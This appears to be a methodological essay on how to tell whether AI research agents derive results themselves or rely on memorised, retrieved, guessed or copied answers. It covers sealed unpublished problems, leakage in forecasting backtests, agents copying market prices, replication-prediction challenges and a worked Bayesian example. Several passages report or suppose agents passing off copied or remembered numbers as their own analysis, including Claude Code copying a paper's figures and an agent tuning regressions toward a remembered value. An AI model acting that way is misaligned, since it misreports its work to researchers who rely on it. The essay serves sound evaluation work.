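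Google's team published a paper on the system, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, in *Nature* on 19 May 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the system as a collaborative partner that repeatedly generates, debates and develops hypotheses. According to Nature Asia's press summary (2026), the researchers intend it to work with scientists, with one always involved. Google's researchers have described the bacterial result as a parallel discovery. That fits the timing, because the laboratory's explanation was still unpublished, but it is harder to call the discovery independent of the laboratory, which had chosen the question and written the key paper.

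One success is also weak evidence of how often the system would succeed. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", and cite the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that developers announce successes and not failures. A stronger test would have used 20 unpublished questions from different laboratories, with a sealed answer and a reported result for each one.

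### Measuring the distance from published work

An unpublished answer can still be close to a published one. The clearest example is problem 2 of First Proof's second round. Its author, Richard Schwartz, had recently proved a conjecture, open for almost 50 years, about how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. He then wrote a variant for First Proof that replaces smoothly bent paper with flat triangles that can stretch and shrink. An AI system would have to find its own proof, or recognise that Schwartz's paper was relevant and adapt its argument, because citing the published theorem wouldn't be enough.

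Three of the four systems solved the variant, all by translating the paper's argument. The referees found that some solutions followed the paper line by line and kept its labels T, B, D and H. Two of the three systems never cited it. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew the paper could solve the variant fairly quickly, while one who didn't might need years. The systems' success is therefore evidence that they can adapt a proof, but much weaker evidence that they could have discovered it.

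The systems generally did best on problems that resembled published results. According to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, Williams suggested that the systems failed on the other problems because their direction and method of proof were further from the published literature, and did not think those problems were necessarily harder.

Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, is better evidence of independent work. ProofCouncil's proof used a different approach from the human proof and established a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. A correct proof that differs from the sealed one is reassuring even if the sealed one leaked, because the system can't have copied it from there.

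Adamczewski and Bloom describe Tao's view that contamination by earlier literature is a matter of degree. At one end, the solution is already in print and the model reproduces it. Towards the other, the model combines known results in a way that would count as legitimate research if a person did it. A tester can estimate where a sealed answer lies on this scale:

- Before the test, the experts name the closest published work and say what their result adds. First Proof's contributors wrote statements like this, covering the novelty, strategy and difficulty of each proof.
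- Specialists who don't know the result read that work and the question, but not the data, and give their best guess. A separate model can do the same.
- After the test, a referee compares the agent's reasoning with the closest work, looking for borrowed notation and steps.

For the co-scientist case, the second check would be to give the 2023 paper to several microbiologists outside the group and ask them how the elements reach new species. If most of them suggested tails from other phages, the system's match would be much less impressive.

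### Predicting unpublished experiments

In some studies, a model predicts an experiment's result without being given any of the data. These studies show how accurate informed guesses can be when the model has no access to the answer.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and about 105,000 participants. They had GPT-4, a model from 2023, simulate people's responses to each experiment's materials, and used these to predict the effects. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, and at 0.90 for studies that were unpublished and so couldn't have been in the training data. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) summarises the work as showing that GPT-4 was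 often more reliable than human experts.

GPT-4 probably didn't succeed by recalling published results, since the correlation was no lower for unpublished studies. But it had no data to analyse, so it wasn't deriving the effects either. An agent that has the data could guess just as well without using them, so a test on unpublished results still needs a comparison run in which the agent doesn't get the data. Asking for an unexpected subgroup result also helps, because it is hard to guess.

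Holding a study out of fine-tuning doesn't ensure that its results are new to the model. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. On studies held out of this fine-tuning, their best model's predictions were 26% closer to the distribution of human responses than those of the model they started from. But the experiments were publicly available, so the original model's training data could have included accounts of some of the held-out ones.

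Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a system two AI research ideas, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training, and asked which would score better on a set of benchmarks. The test set contained 1,585 pairs of ideas from papers published after the base model's cut-off. Their system, a version of GPT-4.1 with further training and a tool for finding papers, chose correctly 77% of the time, while o3 did no better than chance. On a subset about language processing, the system scored 64.4% and human experts scored 48.9%.

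On unpublished ideas, some of them generated by an AI, the system chose correctly 63.6% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, so its advantage over chance fell from 27 points on published papers to about 14. The drop could mean that published papers contain clues that unpublished ideas lack, or that the new pairs were harder. Either way, the result on published papers would have been a poor estimate of how the system does on unpublished work.

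### What Kosmos reproduced

Kosmos, an AI research agent from Edison Scientific, is a closer example for a tester who wants to check a data analysis. It receives a dataset and a research goal, then alternates between analysing the data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours. *Kosmos: An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery* (2025) presents seven discoveries and says that in three of them Kosmos independently reproduced findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that it did not access during its runs.

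That condition rules out retrieval of the manuscripts, but not recall of a finding that was already in a preprint, unless the preprint appeared after every model that Kosmos uses was trained. The findings in unpublished manuscripts are better evidence, but scientists who already knew a result may have prepared the dataset and worded the goal. If the experts have removed irrelevant variables and asked about the one pathway that changed, they have already done much of the analysis. Someone who doesn't know the answer should write the question, and the agent should get the data as they were before the experts analyzed them.

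### Practical limits

Sealed answers are scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimated that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, and each First Proof round has ten. With so few questions, GPT-6 Astra's score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%, at 95% confidence.

Each answer can also serve as a sealed test only once. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes how another system, Ansatz, later attempted the third-round problems using problem pages from the published report. The researchers kept the system offline and removed the authors' statements about their solutions. These precautions were sensible, but the result depends on how well they isolated the system, rather than on the answers being sealed. Future models may also have the solutions in their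 training data.

A conclusion can leak long before anyone publishes it. The experts may have presented it at a seminar, sent a draft to colleagues, described it in a grant application or, like Hairer, left a sketch on a website. A tester should ask the experts about all of these and search for the result before running the agent.

The experts may also have given their unpublished result to an AI company. When the First Proof team tried out their first questions, they turned off the option to share data for training, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30. Google could also keep conversations for up to three years if its human reviewers had read them. For the second round, the team ran preliminary tests through a service that retained nothing. GPT-5.5 Pro wasn't available on those terms, so they couldn't try the problems on it in advance. Experts who have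 used a chatbot to edit their manuscript may have sent it the whole answer. The test also sends the question to the company whose model it uses, so a tester who wants to compare several agents should run them all at about the same time. In its third round, First Proof ran all five systems within four days.

The experts choose which results to seal, and their choices affect the score. In the second round, the organisers dropped one candidate problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had all failed to solve any of the remaining ten in 30-minute trials. The systems' scores may therefore understate how well they would do on the problems that mathematicians usually encounter.

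In empirical research the bias could easily go the other way. If a tester asks a team for a sealed result, the team will probably offer a clear and interesting one, so an agent that always reports an effect will often be right. The tester can reduce this bias by asking the team to list every analysis it finished in the past year, including those that showed no effect, and choosing from the list at random.

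## Using forecasting tournaments whose outcomes are unknown

A forecasting tournament is a prospective test, meaning that nobody knows the outcome when the agent answers. An agent that forecasts next year's inflation rate, for example, can't recall or retrieve it. Nobody can leak the outcome either, whereas somebody always knows a sealed answer and could leak it. Suitable questions are also plentiful. One tournament in 2026 scored 297 in about four months, while each round of First Proof has ten problems. But an agent can still borrow somebody else's forecast, so a good result doesn't by itself show that the agent worked independently.

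### The Brier score

A forecaster gives a probability p that an event will happen. The Brier score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Organisers average the score over many questions, and lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an agent gives an 80% chance that unemployment will fall next quarter, and an expert gives 60%. If unemployment falls, the agent scores 0.04 and the expert 0.16. If it doesn't, the agent scores 0.64 and the expert 0.36.

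If the true chance is 70%, the agent's expected score is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.22. The expert's is also 0.22, and someone who said 70% would expect 0.21. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. One question is weak evidence of who forecasts better, because the agent will beat the expert 70% of the time here even though neither is the better forecaster.

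### How backtests give away the outcome

Waiting for outcomes takes months, so researchers often use a backtest, in which they ask the agent to forecast an event whose outcome is already known as if it were an earlier date. But the model may have read about the event in training. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares telling a model to ignore what it knows with true ignorance, and concludes that the instruction is a poor substitute.

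Using only events from after the training cut-off prevents most recall, but a question's inclusion in the test can still reveal its answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a tester uses this question in a 2025 backtest, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not yet be known. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another revealed their answers in a similar way. A tester can prevent this by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the backtest.

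Questions that researchers write after the event from news reports can give away their answers. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one such dataset correctly by exploiting shortcuts.

Web searches also leak later information, even with a date filter. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only during the pandemic. The pages may have been old, but a present-day search engine selected them.

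El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date filters fail. They took 393 settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus and fetched about 100 pages for each, with the filter set to the day the question opened. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. They describe four ways this happened:

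- A missile database first published in 2017 had continued to add launches until 2023.
- An article from 2016 was unchanged, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- A page that gave its last update as 2020 said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 mentioned no war, which implied that there hadn't been one.

The model gpt-oss-120b then forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. Its average Brier score was 0.242 with pages that contained no later information, hardly better than always saying 50%, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. Leaks would probably improve scores less in an ordinary backtest, because every question here had a known leak and the model didn't have to find the leaking pages among a hundred others.

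A safer method is to save search results while the questions are still open. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) sent queries about 150 open prediction-market questions to four search services every two days and stored the results. Agents could then forecast from the stored results after the outcomes were known. When they repeated the same searches after the questions had settled, the results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92% of questions, despite date filters. Stored results don't stop a model from recalling an outcome, so the rules allow testing a model only on questions that opened after its release.

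### Measuring the leak and adjusting the score

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (*All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, 2026) measure how much of an agent's stated reasoning depends on later information. They split the reasoning into single claims and check when each became public. They then rerun the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate each claim's Shapley value, which is its average effect on the forecast over every order in which the claims could be added. The leakage rate is the share of the total effect that comes from leaked claims, meaning those that became public too late. If three claims have effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the last is leaked, the rate is 0.1 / 0.5 = 20%.

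They tested three models on 2,769 questions. The table gives the range of leakage rates across the models.

| Method | Questions settled before the training cut-offs | Questions settled after them |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only earlier knowledge | 1.0–5.2% | 0.2–0.6% |
| Date-filtered search | 4.7–13.1% | 16.7–18.5% |
| Search plus a check on every claim (TimeSPEC) | 0.8–1.8% | 2.7–4.2% |

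The models couldn't recall the outcomes of the later questions, so the rates of 17% to 18% must come from search. TimeSPEC checks for late claims, searches again to replace them, and builds the final forecast only from claims that pass the check. On the earlier questions, adding this check to search lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points.

The low leakage rates for the instruction alone are less reassuring, because they are based only on what the model writes. A model that remembers the outcome but argues for it using only older facts would have a leakage rate of zero.

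Filters also miss some leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 137 of 10,000 search results that passed its filter stated a fact from after the cut-off date. If such results turn up at random, an agent that reads 50 results has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.9863^50), though the fact may not help with the question.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* describes how to estimate the effect of leaks on the score and subtract it. Even a partial memory of the outcome can have a large effect. Suppose an agent with no memory of the outcome would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the Brier score drops from 0.36 to 0.09. A perfect memory would lower it to 0, so the vague one gives three quarters of the benefit.

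Simply comparing a model's scores on questions settled before and after its training cut-off can't isolate the effect of recalling outcomes, because the model also has more legitimate background knowledge about events close to its cut-off. One paper tested five leading models on questions that were all settled after their cut-offs. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, a difference that a tester could easily have mistaken for recall.

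The adjustment again uses a second model as the control. This model can't have seen the outcomes, but its accuracy varies with the age of a question in the same way as the tested model's. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.15 before its cut-off to 0.22 after it, while the second model's worsens from 0.20 to 0.23 on the same questions. The second model's change of 0.03 reflects the timing of the questions. The remaining 0.04 of the tested model's 0.07 change is the estimated effect of recall, so its adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.19.

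To check that they could detect a known leak, the researchers trained two copies of a model on news-style documents about 988 questions, including the outcomes in only one copy's documents. That copy showed no gain on questions without documents and a gain of 0.063 on questions with 64 documents each. Among real models, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cut-off. Five others showed no significant effect after adjustment, although the test could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

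The result depends heavily on the choice of second model. For one of those five, using the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo raised the estimated effect to 0.055. The adjustment also corrects only an average, so it can't show whether the agent remembered the answer to a particular question.

### Running a prospective tournament

Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI forecasting systems, known as bots, and professional forecasters answer the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions and ten professionals answered 99 of them. A tester could run a similar tournament as follows:

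1. Write each question before anyone knows the outcome, with a deadline and a rule for settling it. One Metaculus question asked whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026.
2. Remove questions that are already nearly settled. Tao and colleagues dropped markets priced below 10% or above 90%.
3. Give the agents and the experts the same period in which to answer, and hide the experts' forecasts from the agents.
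4. Record each forecast with the time, and accept no changes after the question closes. Keep a log of what each agent retrieved.
5. Wait for the outcomes, settle each question by its rule, and cancel any whose wording turns out to be ambiguous.
6. Compare scores on the questions that both sides answered, and report the average difference with a confidence interval.

With 173 bots, the winner's score will be partly due to luck. Metaculus reduces this problem by choosing its team of ten bots based on their results on the questions that the professionals didn't answer. It then uses the median of the team's forecasts for yes-or-no questions.

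Linked questions, whose answers depend on the same event, also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who doesn't know who will win an election but answers every question about the following year as if one candidate had won. If the guess is right, the forecaster may rank first, ahead of someone who stated the uncertainty honestly. A tester should therefore choose questions on unrelated events, or count linked questions as a single piece of evidence.

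### Current results

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's scoring rule, in which zero means that the two teams did equally well. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
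| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals still did better as individuals. Four of them beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

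Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where people and AI systems compete as individuals. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes was in first place and five bots were in the top ten. AFP reported in October that AI systems had finished first and second, the first win for an AI.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also became the first to rank above them on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. By 11 August, its score on those questions was 76.6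 out of 100, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters.

That comparison uses human forecasts from July 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although superforecasters normally do better when they work in teams and update. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute also says the comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

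### Copying the crowd

ForecastBench shows its entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 0.70 on a contract that pays 1 if the event happens is roughly a 70% forecast by the traders. According to Good Judgment, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. An agent can get an excellent score by copying the traders' forecast, even if it knows nothing about the event.

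A high correlation doesn't prove copying, because two good forecasters who read the same news should often agree. Running the same model with and without the price is more informative. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 2,916 such pairs among ForecastBench's own baseline models. Their median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models therefore got nearly all their apparent skill from the price, and their changes to it made the forecasts worse on average.

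The baseline models lacked the tools that the leading entries can use, so the low score of 51.5 may not be typical of research agents. But copying may be common among stronger entries too. In one anonymous entry near the top of the table, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. Dominus warns that this resemblance doesn't show how the system produced the forecasts.

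Hardly any entrant beat the market. Of 527 entries, including the superforecasters, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to a significant improvement, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. The superforecasters had also seen the price, and one wrote that 36% seemed "about right".

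An agent with web access can find the crowd's opinion even if the tester doesn't supply it. Good Judgment describes a backtest by the *Financial Times* in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. According to its explanation of one forecast, the system relied heavily on trackers of market expectations. Although it had not recalled the decision, its agreement with the market provided almost no independent support for the market's view.

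### Separating the agent's forecast from the crowd's

Organisers can hide the crowd's forecasts so that agents can't copy them. Metaculus keeps the professionals' forecasts from the bots for this reason, and Tao and colleagues remove search results that show the question's own market price. With the price hidden, every model they tested was less accurate than the market. Those models used a simple forecasting agent, so specialised systems might do better. Even with that price hidden, an agent could still find other forecasts to copy, such as a bookmaker's odds quoted in a newspaper or the price of the same event on a rival market.

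A tester can measure how much the agent relies on the market price by running it twice. Suppose it forecasts 30% without a price and 54% when shown a price of 60%. It has moved 24 of the 30 percentage points between its own forecast and the crowd's, so it gave the crowd a weight of 80%. Only the 30% forecast is useful to someone who wants an independent opinion, although moving toward the price may be sensible forecasting, since the crowd often knows more.

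Questions with no market avoid the problem more completely. Half of ForecastBench's questions are about future values in public data series, such as share prices. The AI systems do even better on these, with 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the early results in July. The Institute cautions that such questions favour language models, which can look up a lot of data and calculate how often similar changes have happened. Official projections and analysts' reports may also provide expert forecasts to copy, so the tester still needs a retrieval log.

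Organisers can also score only the agent's departures from the crowd, by subtracting its Brier score from the crowd's. An agent that copies a crowd forecast of 60% gets exactly zero. An agent that says 75% gets 0.16 − 0.0625 = 0.0975 if the event happens and 0.36 − 0.5625 = −0.2025 if it doesn't. If 60% is the true probability, the agent's expected score is

0.6 × 0.0975 + 0.4 × (−0.2025) = −0.0225.

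Changing the crowd's forecast at random therefore loses points in the long run. An agent can gain points consistently only by adding information or by using the available information better than the crowd did, so a high score is good evidence of independent skill. A score of zero is ambiguous, because an agent that worked out the crowd's forecast of 60% for itself scores the same as one that copied it.

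The tester should compare the agent's forecast with the one it saw. ForecastBench uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price the agent saw and slightly more accurate, so an agent that copies the older price scores about −0.008 instead of zero.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

In the tournaments closest to research analysis, entrants predict whether a published finding will hold up in new data. For the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams built automated systems that scored each finding's chance of replicating from 0 to 1. The teams received details of the paper, the claim, and key statistics such as the effect size and p-value where available. They could train their systems on the results of earlier replications. Each team could submit up to three sets of scores, and only its best set counted.

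In the first round, the organisers already had the replication results but had not published them, so the outcomes were hidden from the systems rather than unknown to everyone. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* compares all three rounds. The last column shows how much more often findings replicated in the systems' top-rated fifth than in their bottom-rated fifth.

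| Round | Teams | Findings scored | Teams that beat a constant 0.5 | Difference between top and bottom fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 32 points |

After the first round, the organisers gave the systems its results to train on, and the systems clearly learned from them. In the third round, they could still tell stronger findings from weaker ones, but they were overconfident about the findings they rated highest. That round's findings came from a different project on health behaviour, and the replication rate had fallen from 55% to 46%.

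The third round is too small to rank the teams precisely. A system that gives every finding either 30% or 70% scores 0.09 on each finding it gets right and 0.49 on each it gets wrong. If it is right about half the time, its average over 41 findings has a standard error of about 0.03. A team that scores slightly below 0.25 may therefore have been lucky, especially since it could choose the best of three attempts. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* sets a stricter target of consistently scoring below 0.20.

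People have done fairly well at the same task. Their best accuracy was between 76% and 78%, according to Jones (2026), who covered a large replication project for *Nature*. In *The New York Times*, Zimmer (2026) quotes Andrew Tyner of the Center for Open Science as saying of the AI predictions, "It's still not that impressive".

Even an excellent score wouldn't show that a system had checked the original analysis. Results with p = 0.049 tend to replicate less often than results with p = 0.0001, so a system can predict replication better than chance from the summary statistics without opening the data. Such informed guessing is legitimate in a tournament that asks only for a probability.

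### From forecasting to reproducing an analysis

Forecasting and reproduction share some skills, such as finding relevant evidence and judging how far to trust it. If an agent forecasts well without seeing the crowd's forecasts, its accuracy on other tasks is less likely to come entirely from memory. But many forecasts need little more than a base rate and the latest news, so a good forecaster may still merge two datasets wrongly or misread a codebook.

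A tournament also can't show what the agent does when a published answer is available. It would not reveal, for example, that Claude Code sometimes copied a number from the paper when it had no way to compute one.

A tester can bring the two tasks closer by asking the agent to analyse existing data and forecast the result in data that nobody has collected yet. Suppose the study that found a training effect of 0.18 will have wage data for another 1,000 workers in six months. The tester gives the agent the first dataset and asks for the coefficient in the second. An agent that trusts the paper can answer 0.18, so that number has the same role as the market price.

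Suppose the agent instead finds that a few extreme wages inflated the original estimate, and forecasts 0.10. The new data then give an estimate of 0.09, with a standard error of 0.05. That result is about five times as likely if the true effect is 0.10 as if it is 0.18, so a reader who thought the two equally likely should now be about 83% confident in the agent's figure. One success could be luck, so the tester would need to repeat the exercise with other studies. But the agent can't have copied its forecast from the paper, because the paper's estimate was 0.18.

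## Combining the tests into a verdict: a worked example

Each test leaves at least one explanation open, so a tester usually needs to run several and combine the results. An invented case shows how this can work.

A 2021 paper evaluates a scheme that gave free bus passes to jobseekers. The researchers randomly chose 3,000 of 6,000 jobseekers to receive a pass, and found that the passes raised the share in work six months later by 4.7 percentage points. A tester gives an agent the data, the codebook and a description of the methods. The agent has no web access, writes its own code and also reports an increase of 4.7 points. The agent's model has a training cut-off of January 2026, so its training data may include the paper.

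### The case step by step

| Step | Result | Explanation ruled out | Explanation left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date the paper | It appeared years before the cut-off | None | All of them |
| Remove the paper, its code and saved results | A search of the folder finds no trace of the estimate | Copying from a supplied file | Recall, web retrieval, guessing |
| Block the web and log the run | The agent opened nothing outside its folder | Retrieval | Recall, guessing |
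| Compare the answers | They match to one decimal place | Guessing from general knowledge | Recall |
| Ask for the estimate without the data | The model says that the passes helped and guesses 3 points | Ready recall of the number | A vague memory, or one that returns when the model sees the number |
| Read the transcript and code | The code computes 4.7, and no detail comes from the paper alone | Typing in a remembered number | Memory guiding the choice of regression |
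| Reverse the data | The agent reports −4.7 | Giving 4.7 whatever the data show | A memory weak enough to give way to the data |

The exact match makes guessing unlikely. If any effect between 0 and 10 points is plausible, there are about 100 possible answers to one decimal place, so a guess would be right about 1% of the time. A match on direction alone would have been much weaker evidence against guessing, because most people would guess that free travel helps jobseekers.

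The tester reversed the data by swapping the labels of the two groups, which changes the coefficient to exactly −4.7. The tester also deleted a column of pass journeys from every version because that column could have revealed the swap. When run on a null edit that shuffled the rows, the agent again reported 4.7.

### Turning the results into odds

Derivation and recall are now the main candidates. Suppose the tester starts at even odds between them and chooses these probabilities for the two most informative results:

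| Result | Probability under derivation | Probability under recall | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't give the estimate without data | 0.95 | 0.2 | 4.75 |
| The agent follows the reversal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

If the two results are independent under each explanation, the odds become 4.75 × 9, or about 43 to 1 in favour of derivation. That is a probability of just under 98%.

The probabilities are illustrative, but each needs a reason. The 0.95 allows a small chance that the model knows the number and derived it anyway. The 0.2 allows for a model that can't produce the number when asked but recognises it in its own output. If the agent derived its answer, it might still fail to follow the reversal because it made a mistake or distrusted the file, so that probability is 0.9 rather than 1. If it recalled the answer, it might notice that the data contradict its memory and follow the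 data, so that probability is 0.1 rather than 0.

The tester leaves the clean transcript out of the calculation. Agents often don't mention what they remember, so a clean transcript might multiply the odds by only about 1.3, and including it would require the tester to justify two more probabilities.

### When both tests miss the same agent

A model might remember only that the passes raised employment by "about five points". It can't give the estimate when asked, but during the run it tries several regressions and keeps the one closest to five. After the reversal, every regression gives a negative number, so it reports one of those. This agent gets past both tests because its memory is weak.

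Multiplying the ratios assumes that the tests are independent. Of the agents that recall the conclusion, 20% can't give the estimate without data. If the tests are independent, 10% of those follow the reversal, so 2% of recalling agents pass both tests. If the true share is 30%, 6% pass both. The chance of both results under derivation is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so in that case the odds would fall to 0.855 / 0.06, or about 14 to 1.

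The share can't exceed 50%, because only 10% of all recalling agents follow the reversal. At that limit, 10% of recalling agents pass both tests, the odds are about 9 to 1, and the no-data run adds nothing to the evidence from the reversal.

There is little evidence about which of these figures is closest. Zhang and Li found that agents followed reversals about equally often whether or not they could answer the question without data, which suggests the two are only weakly linked. But across the three Claude models, the one that answered the most questions without data also kept the published answer most often. It seems best to report the whole range, from 9:1 to 43:1.

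A smaller edit could detect the agent with the weak memory. If the tester changes the data so that the planned regression gives 2.5, an agent looking for "about five" may drop control variables until it gets 4. Repeating the original reversal would help less. Whatever led the agent to follow that edit once will probably do so again, so three successes don't multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9.

### When the model knows the number

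Suppose the model had answered "4.7" without the data. With the probabilities above, that result has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.8, or one sixteenth. Even if the agent then followed the reversal, the odds of derivation would be 9 / 16, a probability of 36%.

That seems too harsh for a famous paper, because a model may know the paper even if it doesn't use that knowledge. If the model would give the number 70% of the time under derivation and 95% under recall, the ratio is about 0.74. Following the reversal then brings the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. The tester should therefore set these probabilities for each paper before seeing the results.

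### One retrieved page

Now suppose the model hadn't memorized the estimate but, according to the log, the agent opened an image of a press release in the data folder. The image contains the estimate, and the tester's text search missed it. Retrieval is possible again, and the no-data run can't rule it out because the model didn't have the image in that run.

Give derivation, recall and retrieval equal starting chances. What the reversal shows depends on whether the image was also in the folder with the edited data:

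- If it wasn't, the agent had nothing to copy in that run and would probably have followed the data anyway. Derivation and retrieval explain the results equally well, and the probability of derivation drops from 98% to about 49%.
- If it was, the agent reported −4.7 despite having a page that said 4.7. If an agent that copies would do this only 10% of the time, the probability of derivation is about 88%.

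The log would also show whether the agent computed 4.7 before it opened the image. But the simplest fix is to delete the image, rerun everything, and report the first run as contaminated.

It would be risky to assume the agent ignored the page. When Alizadeh and colleagues left the paper in the folder, Claude Code sometimes copied the paper's numbers if data or code were missing. It could not compute the results in those tasks, so copying is probably less frequent in the bus-pass case, but we can't estimate the rate from that experiment.

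### Tests for other situations

| Situation | Main worry | Tests that suit it | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old published paper | Recall | Remove the results, run without data, reverse the data | Medium: someone must build and check each edit |
| Paper from after the cut-off | Retrieval and guessing | Block the web, log the run, run without data | Low |
| Judgement based on documents | Guessing from the background, and recall if the case is public | Run without the documents, change a decisive fact throughout the file | High: specialists must check what each version supports |
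| Forecast | Copying other people's forecasts | Hide them, log searches, run with and without the crowd's forecast | Little labour per question, but months of waiting |

For short analyses, people spend more time preparing the test than the agent spends running it. Zhang and Li analysed 2,944 runs, and a typical Claude run on the original single-cell data took about 30 seconds. But they built and checked every edit by hand, which helps explain why they covered only 22 problems. A tester with an old paper can therefore start with the no-data run, which takes minutes, and then decide whether the result justifies building a reversal.

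### Why published findings seem to clash

Alizadeh and colleagues found little sign of recall when agents reproduced social-science results, but the Claude agents in Zhang and Li's experiment answered 83% of biology questions correctly without any data. The two results are compatible because the tasks differed greatly in how far agents could succeed by recall or guessing.

One difference is that the biology questions were multiple choice, while many of the social-science tasks asked for a coefficient to three decimal places. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a scale from 0 to 3 for how easily an agent could guess the answers. Decimal numbers score 0, and answers that an uninformed guess gets right at least 10% of the time score 2 or more.

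Two experiments show roughly how much the answer format matters. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compares models on identical problems, with the answer options visible or hidden. Accuracy was 12 to 39 points lower when models had to compute the answer in code, even after a correction for chance. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots answered 86.9% of 850 news questions correctly with options and about 70% to 71% without. The ranking of the models didn't change, so multiple choice may be good enough for comparing models even where it overstates what each can do.

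Format can't be the whole explanation. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names, the models had as many options but scored only 27% without data. Options help a model that already knows something about the subject. Also, 87 of the 221 social-science tasks required something other than a coefficient, such as the name of the measure with the largest coefficient in a figure, which an agent could sometimes guess.

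In the social-science tasks with missing data, the agent was also told to answer "No Data" if it couldn't compute the result. The biology questions originally had no such option, so agents had to pick an answer even when the evidence was missing.

How widely a finding has been published also matters. A standard marker gene may appear in thousands of papers, while a coefficient may appear in a single table. The Claude models answered 96% of the marker-gene questions without data, but only 67% of those about changes in the mix of cell types. Similarly, most of the signs of recall that Muthupandiyan and colleagues found involved the oldest of their three software tools.

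Citation counts give a rough measure of fame. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) examines 100 model-generated references and reports a correlation of 0.75 between citation count and accuracy. Accuracy here covers details such as titles and authors, which a model could reproduce without being able to reproduce the result. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that factual recall grows with both model size and how common a topic is. A larger model may recall a paper that today's model can't, so the tester should repeat the no-data run for every new model.

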